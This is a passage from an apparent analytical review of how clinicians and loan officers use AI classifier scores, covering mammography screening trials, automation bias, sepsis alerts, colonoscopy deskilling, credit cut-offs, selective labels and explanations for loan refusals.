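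### Cancers found now and cancers found later

Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, is a better test because these cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the classifier and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The result is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do.

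The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, looks more impressive than this, but sensitivity rises whether or not the extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have appeared within two years. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 262 of 355 without the classifier and 338 of 420 with it. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. Chance aside, most of the extra cancers would therefore have come to light later, or never.

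The types of extra cancer detected are fairly reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and these were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and about half were of the highest grade. None of the increase was in the lowest grade, where harmless cancers are most likely. But *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

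Interval cancers also show why a score should come with a stated time period. Lång and colleagues cite studies of old records in which exams scoring 10 included 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. If 900 of every 1,000 women score 1 to 9, and those percentages apply to the cancer rates in MASAI's control group, a woman with one of these lower scores has about a 0.07% chance of having a cancer that radiologists would find today and about a 0.18% chance of being diagnosed by the end of the following two years. The second risk is about two and a half times the first, but either could be described as "low risk".

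### When radiologists choose which exams to read with the classifier

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was larger than MASAI but provides weaker evidence of cause and effect. Two radiologists read every exam, whatever its score, and each chose exam by exam whether to use the classifier's viewing software. An exam counted towards the AI group if either radiologist used it, and in most of that group only one did.

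The radiologists' choice of software badly biased the comparison. The worklist showed which exams the classifier had tagged "normal", and some radiologists read those quickly in the new software, then switched to their old software for the rest. One reason was that the new software initially couldn't enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the control group contained too many suspicious exams. The researchers abandoned their original analysis and gave the most weight to exams that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the classifier's tag and the pair of radiologists.

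| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the difference in cancers and reverses the difference in recalls. The researchers seem to have done it well. When they repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the classifier, the difference in cancers nearly vanished, as it should have. Still, no adjustment can correct for a reason nobody recorded. Without the weighting, the results show a small rise in cancers and a larger one in recalls.

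The study found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, the usual form of in situ breast cancer. That share is larger than in MASAI, so overdiagnosis is more of a concern. The study followed some women for only 200 days, so it has no results on interval cancers yet. It also did not measure whether radiologists' workload fell. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on exams tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, but easy exams would take less time anyway, and the researchers could not time the control group.

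PRAIM provides even less evidence than MASAI about the score itself. The software calculated a number between 0 and 1, but radiologists saw only a "normal" tag, an alert or nothing, so they could not use the number to weigh up a borderline case. The study tested two thresholds, which the developers had set so that about 60% of exams would get the tag and 1.5% would trigger the alert.

### Whether a score holds for this patient

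Within these two programmes, the benefit varied little between types of patient. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity across age groups and levels of breast density. Eisemann and colleagues grouped women by age, breast density and whether it was their first screening, and found 12% to 23% more cancers in each group, although several of these increases could be due to chance.

The studies are less helpful to a doctor whose patients differ from those studied. MASAI did not collect data on race or ethnicity, and its images came from a single make of machine. Sánchez, who works in Ecuador, searched for Latin American studies comparing clinicians with and without AI and found none that met his criteria, though he notes that unpublished or unindexed work may exist. Until someone finds or conducts such a study, a clinic in Quito that buys a European classifier should collect data on its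 own patients' outcomes before deciding how to act on the scores.

Updating a classifier can change the meaning of its scores even if the patients stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a classifier on past exams. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. A hospital that had calculated how often each score meant cancer would have to do so again after the update. The developers updated the models three times during the PRAIM study.

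### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Population results like these average over cases in which the classifier helped and cases in which it misled somebody, but experiments on individual judgement can separate the two. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Each suggestion gave a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion that doctors use to choose between reassurance, follow-up and biopsy. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

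When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced.

The effect would probably differ in size in a clinic. A real classifier should be wrong much less often than in 12 of 40 cases, and the readings had no consequences for patients. If wrong advice lowers inexperienced readers' accuracy by 60 percentage points, their average accuracy falls by 18 points when 30% of the advice is wrong, but by only about 2 points when 3% is wrong. The drop per wrong suggestion could be even larger, however, because someone who rarely sees an error has less reason to look for one. The problem may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they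 thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

The absence of a prompt from a classifier can also mislead clinicians. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening radiologists read 60 exams with and without a classifier's prompts. On cancers that the classifier had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many errors, but the direction of the effect is relevant to any system that marks only some exams.

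PRAIM's data contain weak evidence of the same effect in routine work. Among exams that the classifier considered normal, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in about 155,000, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group they found 25 in about 107,000, or 2.3 per 10,000. Automation bias could explain the difference, because radiologists who saw the "normal" tag may have looked less carefully and missed cancers they would otherwise have found. But with so few cancers, the difference could also be due to chance, and the groups were not randomly assigned. If automation bias did cause it, a fully automatic system would have missed more than the 20 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group's "normal" exams.

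The MASAI trial suggests that such losses need not outweigh the gains. In its AI group, about nine in ten exams had a single reader, who could see the score, yet interval cancers were no more common than under ordinary double reading. Some women may still have been worse off. The trial compared group totals, so it cannot show whose cancer a radiologist would have found under the other procedure.

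The evidence for training as a remedy is poor. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions contained none. The course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully protect them, and the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with.

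### Confidence scores that pathologists overlooked

Showing doctors a classifier's confidence score might warn them when its advice is weak. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, tested a classifier that sorts biopsies of the larynx into four classes, from normal tissue to invasive cancer. Eight pathologists each read 115 slides once with the classifier and once without it, in random order and at least two weeks apart. When they used the classifier, they saw its prediction, a confidence score as a percentage, the word "high" or "low", and an optional heat map.

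With the classifier, the pathologists recognised 88.8% of the invasive cancers, up from 82.7%, a net gain of about 19 over the 312 readings of cancer slides. Both the classifier and the pathologist missed the cancer in another 19 readings. These errors involved only six slides, and the classifier's confidence was low on all six. In five of these 19 readings, the same pathologist had recognised the cancer without help. The less experienced pathologists accepted predictions of normal or mildly abnormal tissue despite the "low" confidence label, while specialists at least chose a more serious diagnosis.

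Besides following some low-confidence advice, the pathologists sometimes overlooked high confidence scores when the classifier was right. In 15 readings, they downgraded a cancer that the classifier had correctly identified, and its confidence was high in 12 of those. The classifier still did more good than harm overall. The researchers suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions, which seems sensible, but they did not test it.

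The percentage may have been part of the problem. It was the difference between the two highest probabilities, not the chance that the prediction was right. If the classifier gave one class 60% and the next 30%, the display would show 30%. A pathologist could reasonably conclude that the prediction was probably wrong, even though the classifier gave it a 60% chance of being right. After several such cases, the pathologist might well learn to ignore the number.

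Other recent experiments found modest benefits or none. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues (2025) had a junior and a senior radiologist look for aneurysms, weak bulges in arteries, on 100 brain scans. The software outlined possible aneurysms and gave each an uncalibrated probability. In one example, it gave a real aneurysm 37% and a harmless spot on the same scan 22%, without recommending an action for either. The junior radiologist's sensitivity rose from 78% to 83%, or about two more of the 47 aneurysms, which could easily be due to chance. The senior radiologist's stayed at 87%. Both took longer with the software. Its own sensitivity was 74%, lower than either radiologist's, which may explain why they gained little from it.

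In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues had ten trainee radiologists reassess mammograms after seeing a classifier's level of suspicion. The trainees changed their category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. For breasts that experts considered suspicious enough to need action, the trainees' agreement with the experts rose from 72% to 82%. The trainees could see their own first answers, and no comparison group took a second look without the classifier, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again. The study also measured agreement with experts, who can be wrong, rather than with biopsy results.

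Doctors can also give good advice too little weight, as readers did in the radiology study mentioned earlier. If a hospital can't teach its radiologists to combine a model's predictions with their own judgement, it may do better to divide the cases between the classifier and the radiologists, as CoDoC does. But it then loses whatever a radiologist could have added to the cases the classifier decides. MASAI took a middle course, using the score to allocate radiologists' time while still having a person read every exam.

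### Sepsis alerts and the cost of false alarms

A patient with sepsis may need treatment within hours. An alert is useful only if it reaches the doctor before she suspects the disease, and if she has not learned to ignore it. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before it had been independently evaluated. In a 2021 evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays, its AUC was 0.63. According to Sánchez, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a precision of 12%.

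Those figures imply that about 6.6% of the patients had sepsis. In 1,000 stays, the model would flag 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis and 159 of the 934 without it.

| | Patients | With sepsis | Chance of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 181 | 22 | 12% |
| No alert | 819 | 44 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 66 | 7% |

An alert with 12% precision can still be useful. In the German screening programme, only about 15% of recalled women had cancer. Acting on a 12% risk is reasonable if missing a case is more than about seven times as bad as a needless check, which may well be true of sepsis. The bigger weakness, shown in the second row, is that a patient without an alert is nearly as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. Nurses and doctors would have to watch for sepsis as carefully as before and also respond to the alerts.

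If each alert takes five minutes to check, 181 alerts take about 15 hours, or 41 minutes for each patient with sepsis. If the doctor has already started antibiotics in 12 of the 22 correct alerts, the same 15 hours yield ten useful warnings, or one every 90 minutes. Precision is 12% in both situations because it counts all correct alerts, including those that arrive after treatment has started.

Late alerts can also inflate a model's measured accuracy. Some of the information in a patient's record exists only because a doctor already suspects something. If a model's inputs include an order for blood cultures, its score will rise when the doctor places the order, and its measured accuracy will partly reflect the doctor's judgment. Suppose a model scores half the sepsis patients after treatment has begun, and these scores exceed a random healthy patient's score 90% of the time. It scores the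 other half before treatment, and those scores exceed a random healthy patient's 60% of the time. The AUC is the average of the two, 0.75. If all the scores came from before treatment, the AUC would be only 0.60, which is the relevant figure for a doctor who wants a warning.

A fair evaluation should therefore count only the scores produced before the first sign that clinicians suspected the condition, such as a test order. It should also measure how much earlier the scores came, because a correct warning two minutes before the doctor reaches the same conclusion is of little use. The FDA's concern that clinicians lack time to review urgent advice applies here too.

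The 2021 figures describe one version of one model in one hospital network, so they can't be used to judge how later versions perform. They do show how long a weak model can remain in use without anyone noticing. Missed cases are especially easy to overlook because nobody sees them as a group unless someone looks for them.

A classifier can also help by speeding up treatment. Sánchez describes a trial at four stroke centres in which software checked brain scans for blocked arteries and alerted the treatment team through a group message. Patients had the procedure to remove the clot about 11 minutes sooner. The alert sped up a diagnosis that a specialist would probably have made anyway. The trial included only 243 treated patients and was not designed to show whether they recovered better. Some of the time saved may also have come from the messaging rather than the classifier.

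### When treatment changes the outcome

Even an early and accurate score becomes hard to evaluate once doctors act on it. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% risk of needing intensive care within two days, and 300 of them would need it without extra treatment. The ward treats every patient whose risk is above 20%, and the treatment halves the risk, so only 150 go to intensive care.

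The score of 30% correctly predicts the patients' risk of needing intensive care without treatment, but only 15% need it because the ward treats them. An analyst who compares scores with outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates risk. If the analyst recalibrates it, similar patients will score 15%, below the ward's threshold for treatment. The ward will then stop treating them, and 300 in every 1,000 will need intensive care instead of 150.

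Treating the high-scoring patients also lowers the model's measured discrimination. In a larger example, the ward has another 1,000 patients with a correct score of 10%, whom it does not treat. If nobody got treatment, 30% of the higher-scoring group and 10% of the lower-scoring group would need intensive care, and the model's AUC would be 0.66. With treatment, the rates are 15% and 10%, and the AUC drops to 0.56. A more effective treatment would lower the AUC further, even though the scores would be the same.

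Clinicians' responses to a score can also make it look more accurate than it is. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients with a high predicted risk of death, more of those patients will die and the prediction will look accurate. In screening, a high score can lead radiologists to find cancers they would have missed in a woman with a low score. And if a hospital's records define sepsis partly by what doctors order, an alert that prompts cultures and antibiotics can turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one.

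Past care can distort the data used to train a model. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting future spending as a stand-in for illness. American hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm scored Black patients too low. When the researchers simulated a version that predicted illness directly, the share of Black patients among those chosen rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The original algorithm predicted spending accurately, so checking its calibration against spending would not have revealed the bias.

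Hospitals can avoid part of the problem by first running a new model silently, recording its scores without showing them to anyone, so that outcomes reflect ordinary care. This helps only for a while, because patients and treatments change after the model goes live. A hospital could continue to hide the score for a random sample of patients, but this becomes hard to justify if the score seems to save lives. PRAIM came close to this design. Its software calculated a score for every woman, but radiologists chose whether to see it instead of being assigned at random.

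A randomised trial of the whole procedure tests whether patients do better when doctors have the score. For a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, this usually matters more than whether the displayed probabilities are accurate. The trial does not show whether the predicted outcome occurs in 30% of patients given a score of 30%. A doctor who wants to use the number also needs to know which treatment it assumes, for example "30% if the current treatment continues".

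### Detection without the software

Regular use of a classifier may also change doctors themselves. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Quality is usually measured by the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Software that highlights possible growths on the screen raises this share. Sánchez reports increases from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial of 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another of 1,058. In the first trial, most of the gain was in small adenomas. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer.

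In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that after four Polish centres began using the software routinely, doctors there found adenomas in a smaller share of the examinations they did without it. Their study, which Sánchez reviews, covered 1,443 such examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

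Loss of skill is only one possible cause of the fall. The study was retrospective and had no comparison group of centres without the software. Patients may have differed between the two periods, perhaps because of the season or because doctors preferred to use the software on higher-risk patients, which would have left fewer adenomas to find in the rest. The fall remained after a statistical adjustment for recorded differences, but the adjustment could not account for unrecorded ones.

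If the doctors did detect less, they may have grown used to a prompt and searched less actively when none could appear, rather than lost the ability to recognise an adenoma. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose that ability. A reminder or a few sessions without the software might fix a change in habit, but a lasting loss of skill would be much harder to repair. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to randomise doctors to different amounts of software use and follow them for longer, with regular sessions in which they all work without the software.

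The software could still be worthwhile for patients as a group. If it raises detection by 8.8 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, a centre finds more adenomas overall as long as it uses the software in more than about 41% of examinations. With the larger gain of 14.4 points, the break-even point is about 29%. These figures come from different countries, and the calculation assumes that detection with the software does not also decline. Even if the centre finds more adenomas overall, detection is lower for patients examined on a day when the system is down.

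This possibility also complicates the mammography results. In MASAI, the same 16 radiologists read both groups' exams and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's to read. If working with the classifier made them less watchful in sessions without it, ordinary double reading would have performed worse during the trial than before it, and the trial would overstate the classifier's benefit. If they instead learned from the classifier's marks to notice subtler cancers, the trial would understate the benefit. Comparing the control group's results with the same radiologists' results from before April 2021 would help show whether either happened.

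## Loan officers and credit scores

A lender rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, whereas a screening service can follow up the women it did not recall. The lender still has to choose a cut-off score, decide which applications an officer should review, and explain its refusals.

### From application to decision

Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, describe the most common arrangement, in which the lender lends to everyone whose credit score is above a cut-off and refuses everyone below it. A higher credit score means a lower risk of default. The examples below use the chance of default instead, so lower numbers are better.

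Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender €300 and a default costs it €3,000. If an applicant's chance of default is p, the expected profit is

(1 − p) × 300 − p × 3,000 = 300 − 3,300p

The average profit on a loan is positive when the probability of default, p, is below 300 / 3,300, or about 9.1%. Loans with a 5% risk of default earn an average of €135 each, and loans with a 15% risk lose an average of €195.

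Many lenders automatically approve the safest applications and refuse the riskiest, and send the rest to an underwriter, an employee who assesses them by hand. The underwriter can phone the employer, check payslips, notice that a missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, or offer a smaller loan. This work is worthwhile only if it can change the decision. Suppose a phone call to the employer raises a concern about 64% of the applicants who would default and 16% of those who would repay.

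| Risk before the call | Risk if the call raises a concern | Risk if it does not | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.4% | Approve either way |
| 9% | 28% | 4% | Depends on the call |
| 40% | 73% | 22% | Refuse either way |

For applicants with a 9% risk, the lender earns about €3 per applicant by approving everybody and about €132 by approving only those whose call raised no concern, so it can afford to spend up to €129 on each call. The call adds nothing to the lender's earnings in the other two groups, however good the underwriter is.

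### When a lender needs more than a ranking

A lender with 5,000 applicants and enough money for 1,000 loans can lend to the 1,000 applicants with the lowest risk scores, whether or not the scores are calibrated. But to judge whether the thousandth loan is worth making, the lender needs a calibrated probability of default or past default rates for similar scores.

Pricing also depends on the probability itself. If each default costs the lender €3,000, it needs a margin of 3,000 × p / (1 − p) on each repaid loan to break even, where p is the probability of default. That is €158 at a 5% risk and €333 at 10%. A lender that charges €158 because the model estimates 5% loses an average of €158 per loan if the true risk is 10%. A higher price may also raise the risk by putting off the safest applicants or making repayment harder.

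The same error would affect the lender's reserves, the money it sets aside for expected losses. On 10,000 such loans, a 5% risk implies reserves of €1.5 million and a 10% risk implies €3 million. A lender whose model ranks borrowers very well but puts their risk at 5% when it is really 10% would set aside half of what it needed.

### Scores in Colombian credit committees

A credit score can change how people work even when it contains no new information. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomised trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small unsecured loans to small businesses. Its loan officers collect most of the information themselves. For example, an officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal. A committee made up of the officer, the branch manager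 and one or two specialists then decides on the loan. If the committee cannot decide, it refers the case to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information, and both are expensive.

The trial covered 1,421 applications at eight branches over four months. For each application, a research assistant used a random number to decide whether the committee would see the score at the start, see it only after making a provisional decision, or not see it at all.

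Giving committees a score reduced the share of applications they left undecided by 4.6 percentage points, from 11%. Committees with a score also spent about 46 seconds longer on each application, on top of an average of under five minutes.

Most of the improvement came before the committees saw the score. Committees that knew it was coming reached a provisional decision 3.9 percentage points more often than committees without a score. After they saw it, the difference rose to 5.2 points, and they did not reverse their earlier decisions. The model used only the application file, which the committees also had. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score mainly gave people a stronger incentive to use what they already knew, perhaps because colleagues could soon compare their decisions with it. Provisional decisions are also easier to make because they are not binding, but that cannot explain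 why so few committees changed their minds afterwards.

The evidence on loan quality is weaker. About 9% of loans defaulted within a year whether or not the committee had a score. When Paravisini and Schoar compared the eight branches with eight similar ones, defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower where committees had scores, a difference that was only just significant by a lenient test. By the third month, committees were reaching decisions as often without a score as with one, probably because they had learned to guess the score. This would have hidden some of the benefit in the randomised comparison.

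The trial also provides little evidence about whom to refuse, because officers had already turned away or discouraged weak applicants. Committees without a score refused only 0.3% of the applications they decided. They mainly decided how much to lend, and the amount they approved differed from the request by an average of $266, or 17% of the average request.

### Letting lenders adjust a recommendation

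Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied the effect of giving more discretion to lenders who already relied on a model, whereas the Colombian committees had started with judgement and then received a score. The lenders were 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. A company called Credit2B used a neural network to give them a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. In November 2018, the researchers randomly chose half of the suppliers to receive a slider for raising or lowering the limit, with instructions to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

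Suppliers with the slider departed further from the model's recommendations, and their customers' late payments fell by 13% more than those of the other suppliers' customers. The benefit was concentrated among private firms with no social media accounts. The additional discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or private firms on social media. This fits the idea that a person helps most when the model has little data. One supplier's file contained information no credit bureau would have had, a customer's assurance that it would eventually pay because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

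Discretion worsened late payment among customers that several suppliers competed for. Sales orders rose more for the suppliers with the slider, so some of them may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The model predicted only late payment, and a supplier that also cares about sales may have good reason to overrule it. An auditor who looked only at late payments would count some of those overrides as mistakes.

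The experiment measured only two months of outcomes. The suppliers without the slider could also depart somewhat from the recommendation, so the experiment compared more discretion with less, rather than a person with a machine. The researchers did not preregister their subgroups, although existing theories of lending had suggested most of them.

The car-lending experiment in *Rise of the Machines* seems to contradict these results, because the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the human underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones, which are the loans many lenders would send to people.

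The difference may depend on why a case is hard. A supplier may know something about an obscure private firm that the model cannot, whereas a complex car loan may only require weighing many recorded facts at once, which a model does well. The underwriters also did worst near cut-offs where their interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. Loan officers added more to profits when they used "soft" information, which is hard to record as data, and less when their incentives conflicted with the company's. Officers were not randomly assigned to use soft information, so the loans may have differed in other ways.

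More information can help people too, though apparently less than it helps a model. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang describe a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, where staff made better decisions when they had both a large set of data about applicants and the model's explanations. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), the default rate was nearly 12.8% before the company used AI, 10.6% when people worked with the large data set and 5.2% for the AI alone. A fair test would compare profits, or default rates at the same approval rate, because a lender can usually lower its default rate by refusing more people.

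Underwriters can also change a loan's interest rate. *Second Opinions* (2026) found that, among borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, those whose applications were reviewed by a person as well as the AI paid higher rates. The increases helped predict default even after accounting for the AI's own estimate. The study attributes this to the reviewers' ability to spot risky borrowers rather than to higher rates making the loans harder to repay. It also suggests that reviewers may have raised rates somewhat just to be cautious, which would have meant higher rates even for borrowers who would have repaid anyway.

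### Whether people can judge a credit model

An officer who can adjust a score needs some sense of when the score is wrong. Green and Chen tested this with 732 lay people recruited online in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). Each participant read descriptions of 40 borrowers and estimated each borrower's risk of default in steps of 10%. The loans came from Lending Club, an American online lender, and the model's AUC was 0.71.

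Green and Chen scored the estimates as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No model | 0.757 |
| The model's estimate | 0.802 |
| The model's estimate, after giving their own | 0.813 |
| The model's estimate, then the outcome of each loan | 0.779 |
| The model alone | 0.823 |

The model's help looks less impressive when compared with giving every borrower the same risk estimate. Since 26% of the loans defaulted, an estimate of 30% for everyone would have scored about 0.806, which is only a little worse than the model and better than the average participant who simply saw the model's estimate. The participants who gave their own estimate first did score above 0.806.

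Showing participants whether loans had defaulted made their risk predictions worse. A loan either defaults or does not, and after seeing the first result many participants began to predict risks of 0% or 100%. Someone training loan officers would do better to show them results for groups of similar loans.

Participants' confidence did not rise with their accuracy under any of the displays, and under two of them it fell as accuracy rose. Participants also could not tell how accurate the model was. Even an expert might have failed this second test, because everyone used the same model, its accuracy differed between participants only because they saw different sets of 40 loans, and most of them never learned any outcomes. In a more useful test, participants relied on the model more when its estimate for a particular loan was better, but only if the software listed the features that had pushed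 the estimate up or down. In a parallel task about defendants awaiting trial, the same kind of explanation had the opposite effect.

The experiment could not test whether adjustments to credit scores are fair, because the loan data did not include race, age or gender. Green and Chen tested fairness only in the task about defendants, which had 1,156 other participants. When the model's estimate was higher than people's own estimates tended to be, participants who saw the ordinary display moved on average about half of the way to it for Black defendants and about an eighth of the way for white defendants. Asking participants for their own estimate before showing them the model's nearly closed this gap. Loan officers might behave differently, but a bank has reason to check whether their adjustments show a similar gap.

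More recent evidence suggests that people can sometimes recognise a credit model's mistakes. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which some loan evaluators saw the main factors behind the model's recommendation. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that seeing these factors hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the model but made their disagreements more accurate. Evaluators did best when they overrode the model in the few cases where its reasons seemed to contradict each other, but disagreeing too often made decisions worse. The good overrides reduced wrongful refusals without a significant rise in bad loans. Most lenders would struggle to confirm this result in their own records, because they do not know which refusals were wrongful.

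### Repayment that nobody sees

A lender has outcome data only for the loans it made, and the people it lent to differ from those it refused, often in ways that no database records. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Green and Chen's data came entirely from approved loans. BancaMia kept no information on the people its officers turned away before the committee stage.

Suppose a model assigns each of 200 applicants a 15% risk of default. An underwriter interviews them, approves 100 and refuses the other 100. Five of the approved borrowers default. The table shows two possibilities for how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted if approved.

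| | Defaults among 100 approved | Defaults if the 100 refused had received loans | True risk for all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The underwriter can spot bad risks | 5 | 25 | 15% |
| The underwriter cannot | 5 | 5 | 5% |

The lender's records are the same in the top and bottom rows. In the top row, the model is perfectly calibrated for this group and the underwriter is very good. With the margin and loss from the earlier example, refusing the second hundred saved the lender €52,500. In the bottom row, the model's estimate is three times too high, and the refusals cost the lender €13,500 in profit.

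Retraining the model increases the danger. If the lender fits a new model to the 100 approved loans, the new model will estimate a 5% risk for similar applicants. The lender may then approve them all automatically, without the interviews that had kept the risk that low. A bank that follows SR 26-2 and checks its model against real outcomes can do so only for the applicants it approved.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

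Reject inference uses statistical methods to fill in the missing outcomes. The simplest method assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded data. In the example, it would put the refused applicants' risk at 5%, which builds in the assumption that the underwriter had no skill. Another method multiplies the approved applicants' default rate by a factor that the analyst chooses. A factor of five gives 25% and makes the underwriter look highly skilled. Reject inference can show how much a conclusion depends on such assumptions, but it cannot replace the missing data.

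Credit bureau records are better than a lender's own records because they may show how an applicant it refused repaid a loan from another lender. But they still don't show how applicants whom every lender refused would have repaid. The other loan may also have been smaller or cheaper, and so easier to repay.

A lender can learn more from comparing lenient and strict officers if it assigns applications to them at random. Suppose each receives 1,000 applications. The lenient officer approves 900, of which 90 default, and the strict officer approves 700, of which 49 default. If the strict officer would have approved no one the lenient officer rejected, the 200 additional approvals led to 41 additional defaults, a rate of 20.5%. This is far above the break-even point of 9.1%, so the lender should prefer the strict officer's standard.

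The lender can also use this comparison to test a model. It takes the lenient officer's 900 loans, whose outcomes it knows, and removes the 200 that the model rates riskiest. If 55 of those 200 defaulted, 35 defaults remain among 700 loans, or 5%. The strict officer also approved 700 loans, but 7% of them defaulted. This suggests that the lender would do better to have the lenient officer screen applications first and then use the model to reject the riskiest of those the officer approves.

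The method does not show that the model could replace both officers, since nobody knows whether the 100 applicants refused by the lenient officer would have repaid. It also fails if managers give the hardest applications to their most experienced staff. Even with random assignment, officers may differ in which risks they notice as well as in how strict they are, so the stricter officer might approve some applicants whom the lenient one would refuse.

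The most direct remedy is to approve a few refused applicants at random. In the example, lending to 50 of the 100 would produce about 12 or 13 defaults if the underwriter could spot bad risks and two or three if not, a large enough difference to show which is true. The lender would lose about €26,000 in the first case and earn nearly €7,000 in the second. Smaller differences in risk take many more loans to detect. Telling a risk of 8% from one of 10%, which lie on either side of the cut-off, would take roughly 1,500.

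The lender must choose the applicants at random, because an officer who picks the most promising ones brings back the original problem. The lender must then wait, possibly for years, to see whether the loans are repaid. A default costs the lender money and can ruin the borrower's credit record, and laws on responsible lending may forbid loans to people who probably cannot repay. Random approvals are therefore easier to defend just beyond the cut-off than among the riskiest applicants, although the lender then learns nothing about the riskiest.

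### Specific reasons for a refusal

American lenders must explain refusals even when they can't be sure the refusals were right. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a consumer must normally notify them within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or that their score was too low.

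An applicant who is told only that they scored 580 has nothing to act on. If the lender also tells them that it counted two late payments, they can check whether those payments were late.

A lender can find the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with a typical approved borrower. Suppose the approved borrower has a 4.7% risk, which is a logit of −3, and the refused applicant has an 18% risk, a logit of −1.5. In a model that adds up separate contributions, the difference of 1.5 might consist of 0.9 for high debts, 0.4 for late payments and 0.2 for a short time in the job, which makes debt the main reason. With ordinary debts, the applicant's risk would have been 8.3%, just low enough for approval. With the same debts but no late payments and a longer time in the job, it would have been 10.9%, and the lender would still have refused.

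Complex models make it harder to identify the main reasons for a credit decision because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Two reasonable methods may rank the reasons differently, and the ranking may also change with the "typical" borrower used for comparison. The lender should at least check that changing the features it cites as reasons would have changed the decision.

A person's involvement in a credit decision affects which reasons the lender must give for a refusal. The official commentary on Regulation B says that if a lender uses both a scoring system and human judgement, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the cut-off but an underwriter refuses the loan because of irregular income, the notice must give irregular income as a reason, not whichever feature lowered the score most. The lender can't write an accurate notice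 if the underwriter doesn't record why she overrode the model.

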